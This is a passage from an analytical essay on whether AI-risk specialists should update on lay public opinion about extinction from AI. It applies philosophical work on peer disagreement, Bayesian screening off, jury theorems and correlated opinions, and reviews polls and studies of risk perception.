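Premise 2 depends on what "independent" means. Under the Independence principle that Christensen proposes, you may not rely on the reasoning behind your own belief when you assess how much weight someone else's belief about the same matter deserves. Otherwise a specialist could argue that AI is very dangerous, that the public deny it, and that the public must therefore be poor judges of AI, and anyone could dismiss any critic in the same way. Specialists therefore have to set aside their arguments about misaligned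 goals and loss of control, and ask whether they or the public would be more likely to get such a question right.

Specialists can still cite several advantages over the public. They have spent years on a question that a survey respondent may have considered for ten seconds. Many have technical training, and some have evidence that the public can't see, such as the internal company data that METR's reviewers used. Citing these advantages doesn't beg the question, since a specialist who had concluded that the risk was 0.1% could cite the same ones. Christensen accepts reasons of this kind, and says that people often have impartial grounds for trusting their own view over someone else's.

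These advantages matter more for some parts of the question than for others. An estimate of existential catastrophe combines judgements about what AI systems will be able to do, whether they will pursue aims nobody gave them, whether people will notice in time, how companies and governments will respond, and whether the damage could go as far as extinction. Specialists have a strong claim to know more than the public about the first two. A retired diplomat or a factory inspector might judge the response of governments just as well as they do. METR's access to internal data is a good reason to trust its staff over the public about the models of July 2026, but little reason to trust them over the public about how a legislature would behave in 2035.

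Years of study also improve accuracy less when people can't find out whether their answers were right, and specialists have no past AI catastrophes to learn from. Christensen describes a diner who works out the bill on paper, checks it, and repeats it on a calculator several times. She can reasonably stick to $43 even if a friend who seems careful says $45. Her method almost never fails, so the most likely explanation is something strange, such as a joke, which she can rule out for herself but not for her friend. Specialists' methods for estimating AI risk are far less reliable than hers.

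Independence also allows evidence against the specialists. Parents tend to overrate their children's talent, so you can discount a father's opinion that his son is the best violinist in the school without first judging how well the boy plays. People who choose to work on a danger may similarly overrate it, and any fair comparison of the specialists with the public has to take that possibility into account.

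Christensen suggests that how far you revise your view in a disagreement should depend on how likely the other person is to be sincere, well informed and reasoning correctly, and on how strong your grounds are for thinking so. Answers to an online poll do poorly on all of these criteria, because a specialist cannot tell how many of the people who dismissed AI took the question seriously.

In Christensen's model, 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, and the other 1% are nearly always wrong. Suppose you are sure that yours is one of the good ones, and a stranger's almanac contradicts it on a yes-or-no question. The chance that yours is right falls from 98% to about 60%. But if the two disagree on seventeen facts in a row, you should conclude that the stranger's is one of the bad ones and trust your own again. Similarly, a conversation about many topics would let a specialist sort careful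 dissenters from unreliable ones, but a poll usually reveals too little about each person to do that.

So premise 2 is false as it stands. Specialists have good independent reasons to think they know more than the public about the technology, but they don't have independent proof that this makes them much more accurate on the whole question, which includes a lot besides technology.

### When there is no neutral measure

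It's harder to set aside your own reasoning when a disagreement covers many connected questions than when it's about a single sum. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible, and also about whether people have souls and how important rights are in ethics. Even if Ann ignores her reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she doesn't count Beth as a peer. Elga argues that if Ann sets aside her reasoning about the related questions too, there is no fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is, so conciliationism doesn't determine how she should revise her view.

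Specialists and sceptics may be in a similar position. They can disagree about whether untested arguments justify a probability at all, whether greater intelligence brings power over people, and whether earlier technologies are a fair comparison. Once they set those disagreements aside, they may have no agreed way to decide which of them is more reliable.

Elga's solution has the uncomfortable result, which he acknowledges, that people mostly count as peers those who already share their outlook. A specialist who applied it freely would defer to other specialists and hardly anyone else. Betts (2023), in *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment*, argues that advice designed for idealised peers is also hard to apply in real life, because biased people are poor judges of who their peers are.

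Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, thinks that Ann and Beth have enough in common to be worried by each other's opinions. For Vavova, the more you share with someone, the more reason their disagreement gives you to reconsider. A friend who agrees with you about everything in ethics except abortion gives you the most reason, and a homicidal sociopath gives you the least, because you share so little that you have no basis for thinking the two of you equally reliable. Another example is someone who believes the world will end tomorrow because a clairvoyant saw it in the tea leaves. To assess that person without begging the question, you would have to set aside your belief in science over magic, which would leave you almost no grounds for treating them as a peer.

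Vavova adds that when you share too little common ground with someone to judge whether they are your peer, conciliationism doesn't justify calling them your inferior either. It gives no guidance in that case, so you have to rely on whatever else you know. Specialists and the public share much more common ground than that. They accept the same physics and history, and they mostly agree that nuclear war is dangerous. Specialists can look there for a neutral measure before concluding that none exists.

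Vavova's discussion also exposes a weakness in premise 3, the rule that you must move unless you have an independent reason to think yourself more reliable. Christensen had already rejected that rule. Someone who disputed all your beliefs would leave you with no independent reasons, and the rule would then require you to give up nearly everything you believe. He and Vavova prefer a more demanding condition, on which you must move to the extent that you have good independent reason to think the other person is as reliable as you are. The argument against the specialists would then need evidence that the public are about as accurate as the specialists on a question like this one, which is much harder to supply than a reason to doubt the specialists.

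King argues in *Disagreement* (2012) that a belief loses at least some of its support when you can't say whether you or your critic is better placed to judge. Vavova answers that this leads to scepticism about everything. Vavova's answer is strongest when the critic shares almost nothing with you. The public and the specialists share a lot, so King's point still has some force here, and a specialist who can't tell who is better placed should be less sure.

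Philosophers have received conciliationism largely negatively since it was introduced, according to *More hope for conciliationism* (2025). Weatherson (2013) notes in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that anyone who believes peers deserve equal weight should become less confident in that view, since some of their peers reject it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that a fully conciliatory view can give incoherent advice, and defends a partial version that requires people to compromise on many matters but not on how to respond to disagreement. Even this partial version would leave specialists under pressure to compromise about AI.

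### How a layperson can test an expert

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman considers a novice who hears two supposed experts disagree and can't follow the technical arguments. The novice can still use five kinds of evidence: how each expert argues and answers objections, whether other experts agree, how third parties assess each expert (including through credentials), whether either has interests or biases, and how often each has been right before. Someone can use any of these without first deciding who is correct, so they are a good place to look for the neutral measure that premise 2 requires.

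The results for AI specialists are mixed. Anyone can watch a debate and notice whether a speaker answers an objection or avoids it, though Goldman warned that a quick and polished reply may show only skill in debating. Specialists have no recognised credential. Someone at an AI company may profit from playing the danger down, while someone at a charity that studies the danger may depend on donors who think it is large. Hubinger's warning seems to go against the interest of his employer, which would presumably gain from public confidence in AI, though a sceptic could reply that talk of enormous power also helps to sell a product. Agreement among experts helps the novice only if they have not all taken their view from the same source.

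Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. A layperson who can't follow the calculations behind an eclipse prediction can still see whether the eclipse happens. An AI specialist's forecast that models will pass a particular hacking test by a particular date can become just as easy to check, but a forecast of extinction can't be checked in time to be useful. So a good record of predicting AI's abilities would be a reason to trust specialists about future abilities, but a much weaker reason to trust them about how a society would cope with those abilities.

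Goldman's tests therefore support the specialists where their technical knowledge was already a good reason to trust them. The tests give the public no reason to consider themselves the specialists' equals on the technology, but they also don't entitle specialists to complete deference on the probability of catastrophe.

### Evidence from a poor thermometer

The beliefs of someone who isn't your epistemic peer can still be evidence. White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, describes treating a person as a thermometer as using their beliefs as a more or less reliable indicator of the facts. In Kelly's example, your thermometer shows 68 degrees and another person's shows 72. If the two thermometers have been equally reliable, you should be no more confident in your reading than in theirs.

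The same reasoning works when one thermometer is worse. Suppose yours typically errs by 1 degree and the other by 3, the errors are independent, and you have no other information about the temperature. The standard method weights each reading by one over the square of its typical error, which gives yours nine times the weight:

(9 × 68 + 1 × 72) / 10 = 68.4.

If the thermometers had been equally good, the answer would have been 70. The poor one still moved the estimate, but by less than half a degree.

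On a yes-or-no question, someone who is right 90% of the time starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of their own answer. If a person who is right 60% of the time independently gives the opposite answer, the odds fall to 6 to 1 and the credence falls from 90% to about 86%. Christensen makes the same point by noting that a poll with a slightly smaller sample than yours is still worth taking seriously. But you should hardly adjust your estimate of your share of the bill because a child who is just learning to add gets a different answer.

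A thermometer can also be stuck or biased. If its needle is stuck at 60 degrees, you learn nothing from the reading, and you would learn just as little from a public that would rank AI low whatever the danger. If it always reads 5 degrees too low, a reading of 65 means the temperature is 70, which is a reason to raise an estimate of 68. Whether lay opinion is a reason to raise or lower an estimate therefore depends on how the public tend to err, as well as on how often. This applies to a single respondent, but many poor thermometers with independent errors could together outweigh a good one.

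### Screening off

There is a more direct reason for a specialist to ignore the public, which is that the specialist may already know everything the public know. Let H be the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, E the specialist's evidence and L the fact that the public think it unlikely. Then E screens off L when

P(H | E, L) = P(H | E).

Once we have the specialist's evidence, learning what the public think does not change the probability of a catastrophe. Similarly, a doctor who has studied an X-ray has no reason to change the diagnosis because the patient's brother, who has only heard about the X-ray, thinks the leg is fine.

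Bayes' theorem shows what this requires. Once the specialist has taken E into account, the odds change by the factor

P(L | H, E) / P(L | not H, E),

and screening off means that this likelihood ratio equals 1. The ratio has to be conditional on E. It is easy to get this wrong, because lay opinion can be related to the danger and still tell a specialist nothing new.

An invented example shows how. Suppose the public form their view entirely from whether the AI systems they use seem harmless. If the systems seem harmless, there is a 90% chance that the public will rank AI low, and if they don't, a 40% chance. Suppose also that present systems would seem harmless with a probability of 40% if a catastrophe were coming and 80% if it were not. The chance of a low ranking is then

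0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60 if a catastrophe is coming, and

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80 if it isn't.

Someone who knew nothing about present AI systems would get a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.80, or 0.75, from the public's low ranking of AI, and should lower their estimate accordingly. But a specialist already knows whether the systems seem harmless. If they do, the chance of a low ranking is 90% whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so the ratio is 1. A specialist who applied the 0.75 anyway would be counting the systems' apparent harmlessness twice.

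E screens off public opinion only if it contains everything relevant that the public know and the specialist weighs it without error. In practice, these conditions are only partly met. P(H | E) is the credence that a perfect reasoner would reach from E, but it looks like the specialist's own credence, which makes the second condition easy to overlook. Even if lay opinion would not change a perfect reasoner's credence, it might still show that the specialist has weighed E incorrectly.

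In an example from Christensen, a doctor calculates the dose of a medicine and then learns that she has taken a drug that makes 99% of people get such calculations wrong. This news has no bearing on the right dose, and a reasoner who knew she was perfect could ignore it. The doctor can't, even if she is in the 1% the drug doesn't affect, and she should have someone check the prescription. Specialists haven't taken such a drug, as far as they know, but they do know that people make mistakes in long arguments about things that have never happened.

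### What the public might know

The public may have evidence that specialists lack or underrate, such as the long record of failed predictions of doom. In 1968 Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famine on that scale did not occur. Someone who has lived through several such warnings may reasonably doubt the next one, and a specialist absorbed in the details of AI may forget how convincing the earlier warnings sounded.

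Specialists can read that history too, so the issue is how much weight they give it. It deserves some, because the record of earlier, equally confident experts is an obvious check on their own confidence. But nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, so the fact that all such predictions have failed is less reassuring than it looks. Some other warnings came to nothing because people acted on them, as when programmers repaired computers before the year 2000. Those cases are more a reason to trust people's response to danger than a reason to ignore the next warning.

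Another candidate is experience of how institutions adapt. A hospital manager who has watched three computer systems arrive years late knows something about how slowly organisations hand over control to machines. People who work in aviation or food safety have seen rules tighten after accidents. If specialists imagine that a powerful AI system would spread through the economy without obstacles, these people could correct them. But the same experience could also support higher risk estimates, because a manager may have seen staff switch off an alarm that kept interrupting them.

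A poll would be a poor way to collect this knowledge. The answer "1%" doesn't reveal whether it came from twenty years in a hospital or a dislike of science fiction. Elga has a rule for combining one person's judgement with another's information. Suppose you trust a weather forecaster's judgement completely, but you have secretly been seeding the clouds. You should believe what the forecaster would believe if she knew about the seeding:

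P(H | the forecaster's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X),

where X is your extra information. Applied to AI, the rule suggests that what specialists most need from the public is X, the facts about hospitals and regulators. Once they have those facts and have weighed them properly, the public's percentage adds nothing more on that score.

### Dissent as a sign of a mistake

Even if the public have no evidence of their own, their disagreement might be a sign that the specialists have made a mistake. Slight overconfidence at each step of a long argument can double the probability assigned to its conclusion. If a conclusion needs six steps and each has a probability of 90% given the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of about 53%. If the right figure for each step is 80%, the conclusion's probability is about 26%. Specialists can also err in the other direction, by underrating a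 step or overlooking another route to catastrophe, but a group that examines one danger for years may be more likely to miss errors that exaggerate it.

A layperson can notice that something is wrong without following the steps. A waiter who glances at a bill and hears someone say that each person owes $450 knows there has been a mistake without redoing the arithmetic. The public's sense that extinction by AI is far-fetched could work the same way if it is reliable. Such intuitions are probably reliable about bills and unreliable about technologies nobody has experienced, so the public's sense deserves much less trust than the waiter's.

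A rough calculation shows how much this kind of dissent could matter. Suppose a specialist's 10% allows for a 20% chance that the main argument contains a serious flaw. If it does, the risk is 1%, and if it doesn't, the risk is 12.25%. Suppose too that a layperson is twice as likely to reject the conclusion if the argument is flawed as if it is sound, and that the rejection carries no other information. The odds of a flaw rise from 1:4 to 1:2, which makes its probability a third, and the specialist's estimate becomes

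2/3 × 12.25% + 1/3 × 1% = 8.5%.

A factor of two is generous for someone who has never seen the argument. Such a person would probably reject the conclusion about as often whether the argument was sound or not, which would leave the specialist's estimate at 10%. But if someone who had worked through the argument were five times as likely to reject a flawed argument as a sound one, their rejection would raise the probability of a flaw to about 56% and lower the specialist's estimate to about 6%.

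## Whether the number of people who agree adds weight

The opinion of one person who has never studied AI should barely change a specialist's estimate. But a poll gathers a thousand such opinions, and together they can be strong evidence even if each is weak. Whether they are depends mostly on where people got their opinions.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its individual members. His jury theorem applies to votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter must have the same chance of being right, above 50%, and the votes must be independent, so that learning that one voter was right doesn't change the chance that another was. Under these conditions the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

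If 1,001 independent voters are each right 51% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, the majority is right about 74% of the time. On average about 510 of them answer correctly, with a standard deviation of about 16, and 501 correct answers make a majority. If each voter is right only 49% of the time, the majority is right about 26% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

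Under Condorcet's conditions, an ordinary poll would be overwhelming evidence. In a hypothetical poll of 1,128 people, the size of YouGov's American sample in August 2025, 677 (60%) say AI will not cause an existential catastrophe and 451 say it will. If each person is right 51% of the time whichever answer is true, every "no" multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by 49/51 and every "yes" by 51/49. The "yes" answers cancel 451 of the "no" answers, and the remaining 226 multiply the odds by (49/51)^226, or about 1/8,400. A specialist who started at 10% would have to drop to roughly 1 in 76,000. Such a large drop is absurd, so a poll like this can't meet Condorcet's conditions.

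The accuracy condition is harder to meet than it seems when the event is rare. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening. Someone who always predicts that nothing terrible will happen will be right 90% of the time, but the prediction provides no evidence because they would make it whether or not a catastrophe was coming. A million people who do the same provide no evidence either.

Independence fails more often than people tend to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who have never met can still make the same mistake because they have seen the same evidence or learned to think about it in the same way. Twelve jurors voting in separate rooms will probably all convict an innocent person if they all heard the same convincing liar.

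If we consider only cases with the same evidence, such as trials with a convincing liar, the jurors' remaining errors may be independent. But in those trials each juror is probably wrong more often than right, so the accuracy condition fails. A more realistic version of the theorem requires only that circumstances favour the truth more often than they mislead. Larger groups still do better under this version, but only up to a limit. If the shared evidence points the right way in 70% of cases and misleads people in the rest, even an enormous jury will be right only about 70% of the time.

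### How many opinions a poll contains

Statisticians can put a number on the loss. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller set of independent ones. Suppose n people estimate some quantity, each with an error variance of σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The average of the n estimates has an error variance of

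σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of m independent estimates would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the correlation between respondents is 0.2, then 1,128 respondents are equivalent to about five independent opinions (1,128/(1 + 1,127 × 0.2)). As the number of respondents grows, this figure approaches 1/0.2, or five, but never exceeds it, so polling the whole country would still be equivalent to only about five independent opinions.

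| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,128 people | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,128 | None |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.7 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Most of the benefit of combining people's estimates comes from the first few people. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call it surprising how little an additional correlated expert usually contributes. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) examines averages of professional forecasters' actual predictions and finds that each added forecaster improves accuracy, but by sharply diminishing amounts that depend on how closely the forecasters' errors are related.

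The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration. Measuring it requires questions with known answers, which economic forecasters have but people guessing about AI catastrophes do not. The formula also applies to numerical estimates rather than votes, so it gives only a rough result for the imaginary poll. If five effective voters split three to two, the one surplus "no" would lower a specialist's 10% estimate to about 9.6%. If everyone had judged independently, the same 60% majority would have lowered it to 1 in 76,000.

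Even this gives the number of people too much weight if everyone errs in the same direction. The formula assumes that the errors average zero, with high guesses balancing low ones. If everyone's estimate is a tenth of what it should be because everyone pictures today's chatbots, the average will be too. Asking ten million people instead of a thousand would make the average more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

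### Arguments from common consent

Philosophers have debated whether a belief is more likely to be true because many people hold it, mainly in connection with religion. The argument from common consent treats most people's belief in God as evidence that God exists. In *Consensus Gentium*, Kelly (2011) thinks such arguments deserve more attention than modern philosophers give them, and suggests judging a consensus by asking what best explains it.

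If ten people work out a sum separately and all get 138, the best explanation is that the answer is 138. If one person gets a different answer from the other nine, that person should usually accept theirs, even with the best record of the ten, because one mistake is more likely than nine identical ones. But if eight of those nine copied from the ninth, the copying explains their agreement. The dissenter then faces only one opposing opinion, and can keep their own answer if they are more reliable than the person who was copied.

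Kelly also shows that the estimates of less informed people can matter a great deal. You watch ten marbles drawn from an urn, each returned before the next draw, and estimate the share of black ones. Someone else then watches six more draws. If you saw seven black marbles and the other person saw two, you would estimate 70% and they would estimate 33%. The best combined estimate would be 9/16, or about 56%, so you should lower yours by about 14 percentage points even though you had more evidence. If twenty people had each watched six separate draws, yours would be only 10 of the 130 draws.

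The same thing happened on the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, where contestants did much better by polling the studio audience than by phoning the friend they thought most likely to know. Audience members answered independently, and presumably many of those who didn't know guessed, which spread their errors over the wrong answers. An urn or a quiz show is a good model for a public survey about AI only if each respondent has seen something the specialist hasn't.

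Kelly adds that a believable rival explanation for a consensus weakens it as evidence, even before anyone has confirmed that explanation. An obvious rival explanation for AI's low ranking is that many people had never thought about the danger.

### When a follower's opinion still counts

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that people who got their opinion from someone else can still add weight. She distinguished followers who check their source from followers who parrot it. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* discusses this distinction using a logic exam in which one student, Chad, copies from another, Beth.

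Suppose the question is true-or-false and Beth gets five out of six such questions right. If Chad copies her blindly, their shared answer is 83% likely to be right, the same as Beth's alone. If Chad checks her answers before copying them, catching half her mistakes and adding none, an answer they agree on is 91% likely to be right. If Chad is as good as Beth and works alone, that rises to 96%. A follower who checks therefore adds some weight, though less than an independent thinker would.

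Barnett asks whether you could have predicted the extra opinion. If knowing Beth's answer lets you predict Chad's with certainty, Chad's adds nothing. An opinion can be predictable in this way even if nobody copied anyone. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. One person uses an equally reliable method based on head movements and disagrees with all of them. An onlooker should be undecided, because the disagreement is between two methods, however many people use each.

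Many lay judgements about AI may resemble the strut method. If millions of people dismiss extinction by AI because it sounds like science fiction, a specialist needs to assess that rule of thumb only once, however many people use it. A poll can't show how many different methods its respondents used.

### The case for following the majority

*Philosophical Majoritarianism*, a blog post by the programmer Hal Finney, proposes that on most issues people should start from the average opinion of humanity and leave it only for good reasons. Finney asks readers to picture opinions as a bell curve, with the truth some distance to one side of the average. Keeping your own view is better than adopting the average only if your view is closer to the truth. People whose views are closer are all on the same side of the average as the truth, so they make up less than half of the population.

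The share of people who do better by ignoring the average depends on how wrong the average is. It is about 19% if the average misses the truth by a quarter of a standard deviation, and almost 48% if it misses by a whole one. Finney adds that overconfidence makes people think they belong to this minority when they don't.

Finney's argument is powerful because it needs neither of Condorcet's conditions. It works for any symmetrical spread of opinion, even if people copied their opinions from one another. But it is advice for people who have no idea where they stand on the curve, and specialists have some idea, at least on the technical part of the question. Finney also expects deference to work best where people's biases vary and largely cancel out, and the public's biases about a technology that nobody has experienced may well skew opinion in one direction.

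Averaging the public's estimates could move a specialist's estimate up or down, depending on the method. *Challenges of Majoritarianism*, a reply on the same blog as Finney's post, raises the question of whether to use a linear or a geometric average. If half the public said 1% and half said 30%, the linear average would be 15.5% and the geometric average about 5.5%. A specialist at 10% who wanted to follow the majority would raise the estimate if using the linear average and lower it if using the geometric one.

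### Where Britons got their views of AI

British polls give the best view of how lay opinion about AI has changed, because YouGov has repeatedly asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. In 2016, 5% chose "robots/artificial intelligence", and by February 2022 the figure had risen to 7%. Fifteen months later it was 17% (YouGov, 2023). AI was the only cause whose share had risen over that period.

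YouGov linked the jump to coverage of ChatGPT and to a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, that made headlines just before the survey. The statement, signed by senior figures in AI, called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The share of Britons who thought humanity was likely to die out in their lifetime stayed at around 10%. So people appear to have changed their minds about what might end humanity without becoming more worried that it would end soon.

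Answers about nuclear war also follow the news. In January 2022, 43% of Britons chose it. After Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, YouGov recorded 61%, while the figures for every other cause barely changed. An invasion by a nuclear power is a good reason to worry more about nuclear war, but the people who changed their answers were reacting to one event that anyone who studies nuclear risk also knew about. Their number therefore adds little evidence beyond the event itself.

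People don't just name whatever is in the headlines, though. Nearly two years into the Covid pandemic, YouGov found that 30% of Britons chose a pandemic, compared with 27% in 2016, a difference within the margin of error. Perhaps they had noticed that even a very bad pandemic had not brought humanity close to extinction. If so, they were judging the news for themselves, and that kind of checking gives the agreement of Lackey's followers some weight.

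Worry about AI had also begun to grow before 2023. The share of people who wanted the government to have contingency plans for threats from robots or AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 43% in January 2022, then to 64% in 2023. The 2023 statement can't explain the earlier part of that rise, but earlier warnings might. In 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Films are an even older source of such worries. Many people who chose "robots" in 2016 had probably seen dangerous robots far more often in films than in the news, though the surveys did not ask where anyone's ideas came from.

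### Counting the same evidence twice

A specialist who helped to publicise the danger should be wary of feeling vindicated by the rise from 7% to 17%, because much of that agreement may be other people repeating the specialist's own opinion. Kelly gives a more extreme example, in which someone frames a butler so skilfully that everybody reasonably believes he is guilty. The person who planted the evidence can't treat this belief as a sign of the butler's guilt. Specialists who warn about AI are sincere, but they also know what produced the public's belief, and their own estimates already take account of the reasons behind it.

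The error can compound. Suppose a specialist with a credence of 10% issues a warning, sees public concern rise, and treats the rise as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The specialist's credence goes up to about 14%. If the specialist publishes the new figure, concern rises again, and the specialist keeps updating in the same way, four rounds will take the credence from 10% to 36%, though nobody has learned anything about AI.

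Some of the public's agreement may still be new information. People could have dismissed the warnings, so if some of them looked for a flaw and didn't find one, their acceptance is some evidence that the warnings are sound. Following Barnett, a specialist could predict in advance how many people the warnings would persuade, and treat only a departure from that prediction as new evidence. If the specialist had expected agreement to rise by 20 points, a rise of 10 might even be a slight reason to doubt the warnings. Other people may have become worried by using ChatGPT rather than by hearing a warning. Their worry is separate evidence, but it may not be new to specialists, who had used ChatGPT too.

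The same caution applies to later polls, including the American polls of September 2026 and a December 2025 YouGov survey in which 75% of Britons said they were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. It applies equally to agreement among specialists who learned the arguments from one another.

### Whether earlier indifference was more independent

People polled before the warnings had also shared their sources, so their answers aren't a safer guide, even though specialists had done much less to shape their views. In 2016, 95% of Britons left AI out of their three choices. They had read the same newspapers, which seldom covered the subject, and used the same harmless software. Anyone could have predicted that people who had heard little about a danger wouldn't name it, so by Barnett's test the millions who left it out add almost no weight to the first few.

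The two cases differ in that the indifference of 2016 didn't come from specialists, so a specialist who takes it into account isn't counting their own opinion twice. It could therefore carry a little weight, perhaps as much as a handful of poorly informed but separate opinions. But specialists already knew most of the reasons behind it, such as the fact that no machine had ever come close to destroying humanity, and they can't count those reasons again.

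The 83% of Britons who left AI out in 2023 must have included some people who had heard the warnings, considered them and still thought extinction by AI very unlikely. Others had missed the headlines or would have put AI fourth. The first group is the most informative, because they had a reason to change their minds and didn't. To separate these groups, a pollster would have to ask whether respondents had heard the specialists' argument and which part they rejected.

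## How accurate public and elite judgments of rare dangers have been

A specialist who can't find out why people dismissed AI can still check how accurately the public has judged other dangers. Death certificates, impact craters and AI benchmarks allow partial checks, although nobody can score a forecast of human extinction.

### Causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) tested how well Americans knew how common 41 causes of death were in the United States, from botulism to heart disease, by comparing their answers with official statistics. In one experiment, students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, picked the more common cause in each of 106 pairs and estimated how many times more common it was. In another, 74 people estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause after learning one correct figure.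 Some learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the others that electrocution killed 1,000.

The students picked the more common cause of death 71% of the time and the League members 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. People did not reliably pick correctly unless one cause killed more than twice as many people as the other.

The yearly estimates look much better at first. On a logarithmic scale, the typical estimate for each cause had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true figure, where 1 would be a perfect match. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn against being impressed by this. The true figures differed by a factor of more than 800,000, so anyone who knows that cancer kills more people than lightning will score well. These are some of the estimates from the group that started from 50,000 motor vehicle deaths:

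| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Typical estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 190 times too high |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 8 times too high |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 4 times too high |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 2.5 times too low |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 18 times too low |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 20 times too low |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 28 times too low |

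People overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Heart disease killed about 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but the estimates implied a ratio of only 68.

People also tended to overestimate dramatic causes of death, such as tornadoes and homicides, relative to their frequency, and to underestimate quiet ones, such as diabetes and stroke. They thought floods killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed nine times as many. In 184 days of a local newspaper, the researchers found almost ten times as many reported deaths from homicide as from suicide, although suicide was more common. They then explained the problem to new participants and warned them about vivid memories and media coverage, but this made no difference to accuracy.

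The students and the League members made very similar errors, so asking more people would not have removed those errors. When respondents share a bias, a large poll is not much more accurate than a small one.

Psychologists who re-examined these judgements in the 2000s offered a more charitable explanation for part of the pattern. Two accounts fitted people's choices about equally well. In the first, people recall deaths among those they know, which is a small but fairly unbiased sample. In the second, they have a roughly correct sense of how common each cause is, but random error pulls their estimates towards the average. The second account doesn't require a bias towards dramatic causes of death, and it would apply to anyone who estimates frequencies from patchy knowledge, including specialists.

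People tend to overestimate rare and dramatic dangers, and Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that these errors might be even larger for hazards with no adequate statistics, such as research on recombinant DNA. But a specialist can't correct public estimates of extinction by AI for this bias without first knowing that an AI catastrophe is improbable, which is the point in dispute. An estimate of 1% is far too high if the true probability is one in a million, but far too low if it is 30%.

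The flattened scale matters more here, because when a danger becomes 1,000 times as common and people's estimates rise only about fivefold, the estimates reveal little about the danger. Lay estimates of AI risk could likewise be much the same in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, in which case the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. The estimates would still carry some information, because people did rank the causes of death in roughly the right order. But those people had seen relatives die and read obituaries for years, and nobody has comparable experience with extinction.

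### Dread and unfamiliarity

Paul Slovic, who co-wrote the 1978 study, went on to examine what people mean when they call something risky. He and his colleagues asked lay groups and professional risk assessors to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, such as swimming and nuclear power. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. The experts thought it much less risky, but they were more worried than the lay groups about surgery and X-rays.

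The students and League members rated nuclear power the riskiest item, even though they estimated that it would cause the fewest deaths in an average year. They rated it so high because they were thinking about what a disaster would be like. The experts' ratings followed yearly deaths much more closely.

Slovic found that two groups of characteristics explain much of why some hazards seem riskier than others. One is dread. A hazard seems worse if people can't control it, if it could kill many at once, and if the people it endangers aren't the ones who benefit. The other is unfamiliarity, which covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to take effect or poorly understood by science. Dread was more strongly linked to perceived risk. Car accidents score low on both, while nuclear power scores high.

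Slovic's work suggests that the public would be very concerned about a future AI that nobody can stop, because it would score very high on dread and unfamiliarity. Consistent with this, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac in September 2026 that they were concerned AI could threaten human survival. That figure may not support specialists' risk estimates, though, because people also dreaded nuclear power while expecting it to kill hardly anyone in a normal year.

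Dread also makes AI's low rank in the extinction polls a little surprising. Perhaps daily chatbot users no longer find AI unfamiliar. Or perhaps people asked for the most likely cause of extinction think of events they have already heard about, and dread influences their answers less.

### Asteroids as a benchmark

Most possible causes of human extinction have no known probability. Asteroids are the main exception, because craters are evidence of past impacts and astronomers can count the objects that might hit the Earth. In YouGov's 2025 American poll, 22% of respondents chose an asteroid as one of the most likely causes of human extinction, compared with 16% for AI.

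The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs was about ten kilometres across. Objects of that size hit the Earth roughly once every 100 million years, so the chance of an impact in any one century is about

100 / 100,000,000 = 1 in a million.

The chance of extinction is lower still, since some people might survive. Astronomers have also found nearly all near-Earth asteroids of this size, and none is on course to hit Earth this century.

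Anyone who thinks an asteroid is likelier than AI to end humanity this century should give AI less than one chance in a million, the estimate for asteroids. Hardly anyone seems to believe that. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability of extinction from AI before 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, or 10,000 times the asteroid figure. So when asked for a number, even people who think AI is unlikely to end humanity in effect rank it far above asteroids.

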